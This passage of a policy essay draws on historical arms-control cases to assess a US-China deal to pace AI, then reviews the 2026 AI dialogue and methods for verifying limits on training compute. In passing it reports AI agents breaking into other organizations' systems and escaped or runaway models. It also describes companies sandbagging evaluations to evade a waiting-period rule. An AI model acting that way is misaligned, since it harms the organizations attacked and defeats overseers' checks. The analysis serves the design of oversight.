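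The American advantage was the capacity to build warships. *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, as saying that Japan "lacks the power for a naval race with America". He thought the ratio worked well for Japan because the treaty restricted the other countries. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation, reasoned similarly. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he saw that if Japan accepted limits, the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japanese interests in the Pacific.

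The United States was building capital ships when the talks began, and it offered to stop. Under Article III, all five countries abandoned their capital ship programs, except for replacements allowed by the treaty. Japan wanted to keep its new battleship *Mutsu*. Under the compromise described in Naval Gazing (2018), Japan kept it and scrapped more of its older ships, the United States finished two battleships that were already over 90% complete, and Britain built two new ones.

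The United States also agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, points out that this gave Japan a substantial advantage close to home, but also describes the ratio as something Britain and America imposed. Both descriptions are fair, because Japan could not have won equality, but the American concession made the treaty better for Japan than a race it expected to lose.

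The Americans also had reasons to settle. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, calls the race financially unsustainable and says the treaty ended it at a point that favored the US Navy. The threat to outbuild Japan was therefore less credible than American shipbuilding capacity suggested, but it worked because Japan could afford a race even less.

The limits lasted almost 15 years. In 1930 the five countries agreed not to start building any capital ships until the end of 1936. Many Japanese naval officers had never accepted the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave when the treaty expired two years later. Maurer adds that Japan had cheated on its naval commitments.

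Goldstein and Salib assume that China will refuse a deal that keeps it permanently second. Japan's acceptance shows that a proud and ambitious country may take second place for a time if it expects to fall further behind without a deal and gets something valuable in exchange. But such a deal can end once different people are in charge, as it did when Japan left.

### The first strategic arms talks

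In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their strategic nuclear forces. The Soviet Union refused because it was behind and a freeze would have cemented American superiority, as Kieninger (2016) explains in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*.

The United States then stopped building intercontinental missiles anyway, at 1,054, as many as its planners thought necessary. The Soviet Union kept building, but American officials expected it to have at most about 550 launchers in mid-1968, roughly half the American total. When President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in the summer of 1967 and pressed for talks on strategic arms, Kosygin stonewalled or changed the subject every time. According to Kieninger, the Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only after they had reached parity.

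Kosygin signaled in June 1968 that he was ready to negotiate. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) until November 1969. By the time President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements in May 1972, the United States had lost its lead in missile numbers and fallen behind. The five-year interim agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 land-based intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054, and 740 submarine-launched missiles to America's 656.

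The United States was still ahead in missile defense and multiple warheads. It used its lead in missile defense to bargain but refused to do the same with multiple warheads.

**Missile defense.** In March 1969 Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of interceptor missiles at 12 sites. Maurer writes that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics and computing to produce a far better system than the Soviet Union could build. In August the Senate split evenly over money for the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie in its favor. Laird and Packard soon concluded that they would not get all 12 sites, and began to favor a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to the same small number of sites that Congress might allow the United States.

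*Special SALT BriefNotes* (May 1972), a set of American briefing notes, says that Congress would not have passed the full system "under any circumstances", and that even a four-site version tended to win support only as a "bargaining chip".

It was a useful one because Soviet leaders wanted to avoid an expensive race in defenses. In April 1970 their negotiators quickly accepted the idea of very low limits, and in December they formally offered an agreement on missile defense alone, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. Washington held out for limits on offensive missiles as well, which Moscow accepted in 1971. The interim agreement slowed the Soviet missile buildup. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, later reduced to one, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. American negotiators had limited an ongoing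 Soviet buildup by giving up defenses that the United States might never have built.

**Multiple warheads.** A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States first tested one in August 1968. With MIRVs, it could double or triple the number of warheads on its missiles without building more missiles, and send more warheads than any Soviet defense could stop.

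Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted to ban MIRVs before either country deployed them. In 1969 he proposed that both countries "stop where we are" on offensive and defensive weapons. He warned that if negotiators left one weapon unrestricted, they would only divert the arms race into it. His agency predicted that by 1978 the large Soviet SS-9 missile could carry up to eight such warheads.

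Nixon would not let Smith present the proposal. Under pressure from Congress, the administration did offer a MIRV ban in April 1970, but Kieninger shows that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, designed the offer to fail. It required inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow was known to oppose, and it would have banned testing and deployment but not production. The United States had nearly finished testing and the Soviet Union had not started, so a ban on tests would have frozen the American lead. Moscow responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment that would have left it free to test.

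In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the agreement had confined competition to technology, where America had a significant advantage. The agreement allowed the United States missiles that could carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. It was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles, which were larger than the American ones and could carry more.

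By April 1973 Kissinger was warning Nixon that unlimited Soviet MIRVs could eventually put America at a disadvantage. In May he sought the limits he had earlier declined to trade for, proposing a freeze that would have left the United States with MIRVs on its land-based missiles and the Soviet Union without them. He privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward", and Brezhnev flatly rejected it. In November 1974 the two countries agreed in outline that each could have up to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads. The American lead had lasted five years, measured from the first American test to the first Soviet one.

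Kissinger defended himself in 1983 in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that MIRVs were the only new offensive weapon Congress was funding, that American officials doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to be dangerous, and that Soviet negotiators had ignored American hints about a ban. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, finds this disingenuous and asks why anyone would merely hint at something so important. Arms Control Wonk (2016) says officials also argued, half-heartedly, that keeping MIRVs would give them leverage in the next round, and calls that argument "a risible excuse".

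Kieninger considers the whole policy self-defeating, and the Soviet deployments are evidence for his view. But he acknowledges that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's standstill. If Moscow would have refused, keeping MIRVs out of the deal harmed the United States much less than his account suggests.

Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, describes a group of recent historians who judge American policy in the 1970s differently. They think Washington used arms control to compete, by limiting the Soviet Union's ability to build large numbers of missiles while leaving American high technology free. Cameron argues that the Reagan and first Bush administrations used the same strategy in the next round of talks, and that it succeeded. The 1991 START I treaty cut the heavy Soviet missiles that Washington feared most and left the most advanced American weapons relatively unconstrained.

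The Soviet Union's condition helps reconcile these accounts. In the early 1970s it had the means to copy MIRVs, so the American lead in them, which the deal left out, soon disappeared. By 1991 it was close to collapse and had little hope of matching American technology. A leader can exclude its best weapons from a deal and still get good terms if its rival is unable to catch up, but few people would describe China's AI industry as unable to catch up.

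### NATO's dual-track decision and the 1987 treaty

In the fourth case, NATO had no lead in the type of weapon under negotiation. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three accurate warheads and could hit most western European capitals from deep inside Soviet territory. The United States had given up land-based missiles of that range in the 1960s.

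On 12 December 1979, NATO ministers acknowledged Soviet superiority in this class of weapon and chose "two parallel and complementary approaches" (NATO, 1979). The United States would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in western Europe from 1983, while negotiating limits with Moscow. European Leadership Network's *The Demise of the INF Treaty* (2019) quotes NATO's offer to "halt, modify or reverse" the deployment if the two countries reached a concrete agreement. In another article, Kieninger writes that the plan rested on a belief that lasting arms control had to begin with a buildup.

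*The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) shows how long this took. Talks opened in Geneva in November 1981. President Reagan offered to cancel all 572 missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its own. Most analysts considered this proposal, known as the zero option, hopeless. The Soviet side proposed equal limits that counted British and French weapons and so left no room for new American ones. During a walk in the woods in mid-1982, the two chief negotiators discussed a compromise of 75 launchers each in Europe, with no Pershing IIs. The Pentagon opposed it and Moscow did not support it.

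Bohlen and colleagues think Moscow hoped that protests in the five countries due to host the missiles would stop the deployment. The protests didn't stop it, and the Soviet delegation walked out when the first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany in November 1983.

By the end of 1984 Moscow was quietly signalling that it was ready to resume, and the talks reopened in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. That October he dropped the demand for compensation for British and French weapons. A year later he accepted the zero option for Europe, and in July 1987 he extended it to Asia. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. Within three years of the treaty taking effect, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, most of them Soviet. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew over a new Russian missile.

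Historians disagree about what moved Gorbachev. Wittner summarizes the dispute in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. George H. W. Bush claimed in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked, and the historian John Lewis Gaddis has argued something similar. Gorbachev and two of his senior officials, Anatoly Chernyaev and Anatoly Dobrynin, denied that American military power had intimidated them. Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, emphasizes Reagan's sincerity, his strong desire to negotiate and his wish to abolish nuclear weapons, which reassured Gorbachev.

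In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton use Soviet memoirs and interviews to show that Soviet military planners had concluded years earlier that nobody could win a nuclear war in Europe. They quote Dobrynin's view that Reagan's belligerence produced "just the opposite" of what Washington intended, because Moscow dug in for a long confrontation. In their account, Gorbachev wanted to end an arms race that was ruining the Soviet economy, and he came to trust Reagan through repeated meetings.

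The same evidence partly supports the case for strength. Gorbachev called the Pershing II "a gun pressed to our temple", and his generals drafted a sweeping disarmament plan in 1985 partly to get rid of it. Even before Gorbachev took over, Moscow had shown that it wanted to resume talks. The deployment therefore probably helped to bring the Soviet Union back to negotiations, while the far-reaching concessions that followed owed more to the new leader. Bohlen and colleagues count both NATO's resolve and political change in Moscow among six reasons for success.

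America's lead in another technology delayed the deal. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev tied any agreement on these missiles to limits on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program for missile defense in space. Reagan refused. By early 1987 Soviet scientists had helped persuade Gorbachev that the system was not feasible, and he had come to see the United States as less of a threat. As his fear of American technology faded, he became more willing to sign. That February he separated the two issues, and the treaty followed within ten months.

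The United States also used its leverage to get more than the original deal. Secretary of State George Shultz insisted that the treaty include a new Soviet missile, the Oka, even though its tested range of 400 kilometers was below the agreed minimum of 500. He said the United States would otherwise have to deploy a similar missile. Gorbachev gave way without consulting his top commanders, and the Soviet Union had to destroy 239 Okas. His defense minister called the concession a "state crime". Gorbachev was able to replace him soon afterwards, when a West German amateur pilot flew a small plane through Soviet air defenses and landed in the middle of Moscow. An American negotiator could not count on a similar accident to help a Chinese leader overcome opposition to a deal.

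### What the four cases have in common

| | Baruch Plan | Washington treaty | First strategic arms talks | Dual-track decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How large was the lead? | A monopoly, three years before the first Soviet test | Far greater building capacity | Two to one in land-based missiles in 1968, gone by 1972; five years in multiple warheads | None; NATO was behind in this class |
| Was the leader building? | Yes | Yes, until the treaty | It had stopped adding missiles but was adding warheads | Yes, to an announced schedule |
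| What did it offer? | Its bombs and secrets, once controls were working | Its building program, and a promise not to fortify Pacific bases | Limits on missile defense | To cancel or remove the new missiles |
| Did the rival negotiate? | It talked but did not settle | Yes, within three months | Yes, but only near parity | Yes, after a walkout and a change of leader |
| How long did the result last? | No agreement | Almost 15 years | 30 years for missile defense | 31 years |

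The agreements that lasted reduced a threat the rival feared. Japan faced a smaller American fleet, and the Soviet Union got limits on American missile defense and then the removal of the Pershing IIs. When the United States kept its advantage out of the deal, as it did with multiple-warhead missiles, the Soviet Union built its own. The Baruch Plan is a less clear example, because the United States did offer to give up its bombs, but the Soviet Union would have had to accept controls long before it saw any benefit.

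This pattern counts against Amodei's wish to keep export controls in place whatever China agrees to. China wants chips more than anything else from the United States, and keeping them out of the negotiations would repeat Kissinger's approach to multiple warheads. NATO's approach was closer to what Goldstein and Salib recommend for AI. NATO announced what it would do and when, said what would make it stop, and then carried out the threat and the promise. The promise was easier to believe because NATO had not yet deployed the missiles when it made the offer, whereas American chip controls are already in force.

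Amodei could reply that the United States isn't trying to trade away chips for the sake of it, because the lead they protect also insures it against Chinese cheating. Nixon's officials made much the same argument for MIRVs. It is a reasonable argument for keeping an advantage, but it doesn't explain why the other side should sign an agreement.

### Which case is most like pacing within a lead

The American halt at 1,054 missiles is the closest precedent for a slowdown that begins before the rival has agreed to anything. The United States stopped adding missiles but kept its technological edge, the Soviet Union kept building at full speed, and talks began in earnest when the gap in numbers had nearly closed. If China behaved as the Soviet Union did, it would use an American slowdown to catch up and negotiate afterwards. The United States would gain extra time for safety work but lose the leverage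 that Amodei hopes to gain from the lead.

The halt had a different purpose from pacing. American planners stopped because more missiles would have added little to their security, and they did not make the halt depend on what Moscow did. Amodei's slowdown would end before China caught up, so waiting should appeal less to Chinese leaders than it did to Soviet ones.

Time is another difference. Eight years passed between the 1964 freeze proposal and the first SALT agreements, and another eight-year gap separated NATO's decision from the INF Treaty. The Washington conference took three months, but it dealt with ships that everyone could see and a race that nobody wanted to pay for. An American lead of four to eight months in AI leaves no time for talks like those with the Soviet Union, and a lead of two years would leave very little.

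Governments also owned the weapons in all four cases. Nixon could offer to limit Safeguard because no one else could build it, while private companies hold the American lead in AI. Scrapping battleships saved taxpayers money, but a developer that gives up a more capable model could lose customers, which makes restraint in AI harder to sustain at home.

Counting is also harder with AI. A diplomat in 1922 could list battleships by name, and satellites could later find missile silos. Missiles with multiple warheads are a closer parallel to AI. American intelligence could detect their test flights, but satellite images could not show whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or several, so the chance of an easily verified ban disappeared as testing progressed. AI development has even fewer visible signs than a missile test, and a ban on a dangerous capability may likewise be much easier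 to verify before anyone has it.

Finally, AI can help design its successors, unlike battleships or missiles. The Soviet Union could wait in the 1960s because the American lead in missiles was not growing by itself and could be closed with money and steel. Recursive self-improvement could make it impossible for China to catch up this way. China would then have much more reason to settle early than the Soviet Union had, but it would also be unable to respond to a broken agreement by catching up, as the Soviet Union could by building more missiles.

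## What China has agreed to so far and what a pacing deal would have to verify

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. In November, according to the United States, the two countries' presidents also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither country has promised to develop AI more slowly.

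### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

The idea of official talks predates Amodei's essay, but the first round came after it. Mitchell (2026), in *AI Race May Be on the Docket for Trump's Meeting With Xi*, reported in early May that both governments were considering official AI talks, which would be the first of Trump's second term. By July they were planning a September meeting, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected the two sides to try to settle basic terms, such as "what defines a frontier AI model".

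Economic officials from both countries held the first round of the dialogue in New York, a few days before Xi Jinping's state visit of 23–25 September. They discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The talks took place during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

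After the visit, each government published its own account of the result. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which otherwise match closely. Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another round in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the State Council kept using "AI". The difference hardly matters in itself, but it is a reason to be careful with anything that only one government has announced.

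In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plans included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

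Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention a military agreement. In it, Xi says more generally that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account, and Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Beijing has not confirmed the wider promise, so Bessent's statement is the only evidence for it so far.

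It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), published on the Chinese news site Caixin on 24 November, had a caption that still described the round as set for that month. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have replaced the round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Warnings and limits

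An incident channel obliges each government, at most, to tell the other what has gone wrong. A company could report every accident promptly and keep developing AI at full speed. Talks about testing methods also leave each country free to release whatever it likes. The military promise restricts how armed forces use AI, but not how capable a model developers may build.

Even the channel was unfinished in mid-November. Neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Hotlines between the two countries have a mixed record. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

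The Chinese side seems to want more than a telephone line. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints three aims for the November round set out by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. The first is to agree on how to grade risks, including which model behaviors count as a serious loss of control. The second is to decide which incidents the two countries must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should follow if one of them fails to report. The third is to bring more countries into the discussion. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that there had been too little time in September for such specifics.

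These proposals still concern information, but grading risks could lead further. In late August the same account had asked the United States to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. It also raised the possibility of "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Such regulation would be a real but narrow limit. As another intermediate step, Abiri suggests that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

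Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress urged Washington to seek an "AI red phone", a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a joint commitment to publish safety research, and a statement in which both presidents promised to discuss pacing. The governments agreed to the red phone and to further talks, but not to talks about pacing. The shared definition was still on Yuyuan Tantian's list for November.

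China is not a party to the other agreement of that autumn, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary pact at the end of September, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and Nvidia attended the White House meeting. The accord is not legally binding, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, although the White House was considering giving it legal force (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026)).

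The Accord could still matter to Beijing, given Yuyuan Tantian's condition that American companies face audits first. The Center for American Progress thought the United States had mostly met this condition even before the Accord, because it had held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Illinois had passed a law requiring independent audits from 2028. That seems generous, since Washington kept its rules for frontier models secret, and rules they cannot read do little to reassure Chinese officials. Voluntary audits help only if someone outside the companies sees the results.

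### Why China agreed

The agreements reached since May give little support to Bessent's claim that month that the American lead was why Beijing wanted to talk. A country bargaining from strength should get better terms than its rival, but in September both sides accepted the same duties. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again. Xi still met Trump, but China's position did not visibly change. He repeated a call for human control of AI that he had made in the summer.

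Bessent also told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington still lets them buy, because China is trying to build up its own chip industry. He thinks China is many years behind. Even so, Washington will find it hard to win concessions by offering chips that China is reluctant to order, although better chips might be more tempting.

Chinese commentators, by contrast, say Washington asked for the talks because it feared losing its edge, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). Each side prefers to think the other sought the talks, and neither has offered much evidence.

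Trade explains the timing better. Bessent runs both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, and officials held the September meetings on the two subjects together. The September package included work toward lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a Chinese promise to buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028 (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The two presidents planned to meet four times in one year and needed things to announce, and an incident channel required little of either.

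Some of this would probably have happened under any two leaders. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and the agreement on nuclear weapons followed six months later. Chinese leaders also want other countries to treat China as an equal in making rules for AI, and a formal dialogue with Washington helps with that whether or not it makes AI safer.

But trade and habit do not explain why the two governments chose a channel for incidents. In May the American side mainly wanted to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. In July OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems. By September Bessent was calling runaway agents one of the main risks on which the two countries should reach a common view, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian was asking how quickly each side would report a model that had escaped.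 Fear of accidents is the most natural explanation for that change. This explanation is less convincing for the American side because Trump publicly dismissed the danger, though the officials who negotiated may have been more worried than he was.

The summit calendar and the trade talks probably brought about the agreement in September, with the July accidents shaping what went into it. American leverage isn't needed to explain either. However, the 2026 talks have not tested Amodei's argument, because it concerns a deal in which Beijing would hold back its own companies, and nobody has yet asked China for a major concession.

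### What might persuade Beijing to slow down

The Center for American Progress argues that the Chinese Communist Party has its own reason to fear a rogue AI, because the party cares above all about staying in power and an AI causing chaos across the country would threaten its rule. In the think tank's view, the party probably worries less about Chinese developers, which it believes it controls, than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors.

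If that is right, the party has good reason to want warnings from Washington and American restraint, but little reason to restrain Chinese companies. The same fear can lead it to support a hotline but not a pacing deal. This makes more plausible Scott Singer's suggestion, in Leicht and Singer, that Beijing may change its stance once Chinese companies see catastrophic risks in their own models.

The size of the American lead suggests roughly when Singer's prediction could be tested. If Chinese models trail by four to eight months, models as capable as the ones behind the July incident should appear in China between November 2026 and March 2027. They could appear somewhat later, because OpenAI was testing those agents internally and the usual estimates compare released models. Even then, the models might not misbehave, and a Chinese company that had such an accident might hide it.

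American officials could also help Beijing learn from American accidents. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls honesty about what the United States is observing "a huge way to influence China". The Center for American Progress quotes her and proposes a technical briefing on the July incident, with time for Chinese questions. The briefing would not reduce the American lead, although officials would have to avoid teaching China how to build better hacking agents.

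Alvin Wang Graylin, the technology entrepreneur who rejects the idea that China would press ahead while America slowed down, goes further than Singer. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that China has a different goal from the United States. Many American executives and officials believe that whoever first builds AI as capable as a person will use it to build something far stronger and then dominate. Graylin thinks China's government wants AI that is good enough, in as many businesses as possible. He says its AI Plus plan aims for adoption across about 70% of industry within four or five years and 90% within nine or ten. He puts Chinese spending at $50–80 billion a year, compared with more than $1 trillion in the United States.

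He also points out that China already regulates AI more tightly than America or Europe. Developers must have their models certified before release, and the Cyberspace Administration of China has checked more than 700 of them. Developers can be held liable for harm, and rules restrict addictive content and virtual girlfriends and boyfriends. This is good evidence that Beijing will accept some drawbacks in order to control AI, but weaker evidence that it fears losing control of a model, because the checks also cover political messaging, which the party has always policed.

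If Graylin is right, a pacing deal would require less of China than most Americans assume, since Chinese companies could go on spreading existing models through the economy. The United States would also have less leverage, because a country that isn't trying to reach the frontier first loses little by falling further behind. But Graylin allows that one or two Chinese developers are trying to get there first, as the Americans are. A deal would have to bind those companies, and China's promise would mean little without a way to check on them.

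### Finding the chips behind large training runs

A limit on AI development would need verification, unlike a hotline, because a country that secretly broke the limit could gain an advantage while the other held back. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

A limit on large training runs is the easiest to check, because such runs need many advanced chips running for weeks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty limits each training run to 10<sup>24</sup> operations and allows up to 16 H100 chips to go unmonitored. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, so 16 unmonitored chips would need about five years to reach the training limit.

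The table extends the calculation to larger hidden clusters and to a looser limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold that California's SB 53 law uses to define a frontier model. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 22 kilowatts |
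| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | 14 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | 140 megawatts |

A cluster of 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can spot the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, and grid records can confirm how much power it uses. A cluster of 1,000 chips could go unnoticed in an ordinary warehouse. So a strict limit is much harder to verify than a loose one, because a much smaller hidden cluster could break it.

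Inspectors would therefore want to count chips as well as look for buildings. New chips are fairly easy to count because only a few factories can make them. Chips already sold are harder to count, especially smuggled ones, since Chinese buyers would have to admit to having them. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors under its Plan A to locate about 98.5% of existing chips. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the missing 1.5% would come to 300,000. Those chips could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about ten days if they were gathered in one place. They would also need some 420 megawatts, so inspectors would have to use the power supply to detect the chips they had failed to count. A cheater could spread the chips over many smaller sites, but training would be slower.

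In an interview, Graylin describes a Chinese food delivery company that trained a near-frontier model on 50,000 Huawei chips and released it with no notice. A deal would have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and any company with enough money to buy them, not just a few famous ones.

Chips could also be located by having them answer coded signals from a nearby server. Because signals travel no faster than light, a chip whose answer comes back within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometers from the server. This would reveal where a chip is without revealing what it is doing. But neither China nor the United States is likely to trust the other's tracking devices in its data centers. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20 chip it sold in China.

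### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know about a data center still have to find out whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Researchers have proposed a way to check this that doesn't require handing over the model.

1. While the chips run, the operator records which programs they ran and on what data, and saves copies of the model at intervals.
2. The operator gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each part of the record. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes them later.
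3. The inspectors pick some parts at random.
4. A separate computer, locked in a room at the site, repeats that work and reports only whether the results agree.

Checking a small share of the work can be enough to catch a forbidden training run. If inspectors repeat 1% of all the work and the run fills 500 parts of the record with false entries, the chance that they miss every one is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

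That figure holds only if each false entry would fail its check and the record covers every chip, and both are hard to guarantee. Identical programs can give slightly different results on different chips, so the comparison has to allow for small errors, which a clever cheater might exploit. Researchers have tried such methods on small models, but a treaty would need them to work in a data center with 100,000 chips and against a government trying to cheat. The two countries would also have to agree on who builds the computer in the locked room. The treaty's drafters accept that verification could leak sensitive information, and inspectors might learn how to build an American company's models.

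A limit on compute for AI research would be harder to enforce. Under one of the AI Futures Project's rules, companies would devote at least 70% of their compute to customers. Inspectors could add up the customers' usage and compare it with the total. But a company could set up a false customer to run its own experiments. It could also train its next model on answers the current one produced for real customers.

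Engineers have suggested limiting the connections between groups of chips instead. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a few can answer a customer's question. Slow connections would therefore hinder large training runs but allow most commercial use. They would do less against newer methods in which a model mostly generates attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, because generating attempts looks much like serving customers. Counting chips would also not reveal that a researcher had thought of a more efficient method. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model by two thirds each year, then after two years a fixed limit would allow models that would originally have needed nine times as much compute.

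### Checking a waiting period

Under Amodei's waiting period, inspectors would have to know when a company finished a model, whether it was significantly more capable than the last one, and what the company did with it during the next 60 to 90 days. Fingerprints could help them determine when the model was finished and how it was used. A company would register a fingerprint of each new model, and inspectors would sample its research computers to see which models were running on them.

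A fingerprint proves that a model existed by a certain date, but the company could already have been using it for a month. Capability is even harder to verify. A company could avoid triggering the rule by splitting a large improvement into small ones, or by testing its model half-heartedly so that it scored low. Inspectors would need to run their own tests on unreleased models, which are the companies' most valuable secrets. Embedded evaluators could do much of this inside American companies, but Beijing would want them to be its own people or to come from a country it trusted. Washington would want the same in China.

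One advantage of a waiting period over the other limits is that inspectors could tolerate some cheating, provided they noticed before it became a habit. A company that ignored the waiting period once would gain perhaps three months, plus any extra progress the new model brought in that time. A country that secretly trained a much more powerful model could gain far more. The gain from ignoring a waiting period would grow if AI took over most AI research, so this advantage is greatest now.

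The methods also differ in how soon the two countries could use them. Satellites, electricity records and factory sales figures already exist, and they could support a loose limit on the largest training runs. Locked-room checks need machines that both governments trust. Engineers would have to build these machines, attack them to find their weaknesses, and install them at every large data center, which could easily take longer than America's lead of four to eight months.
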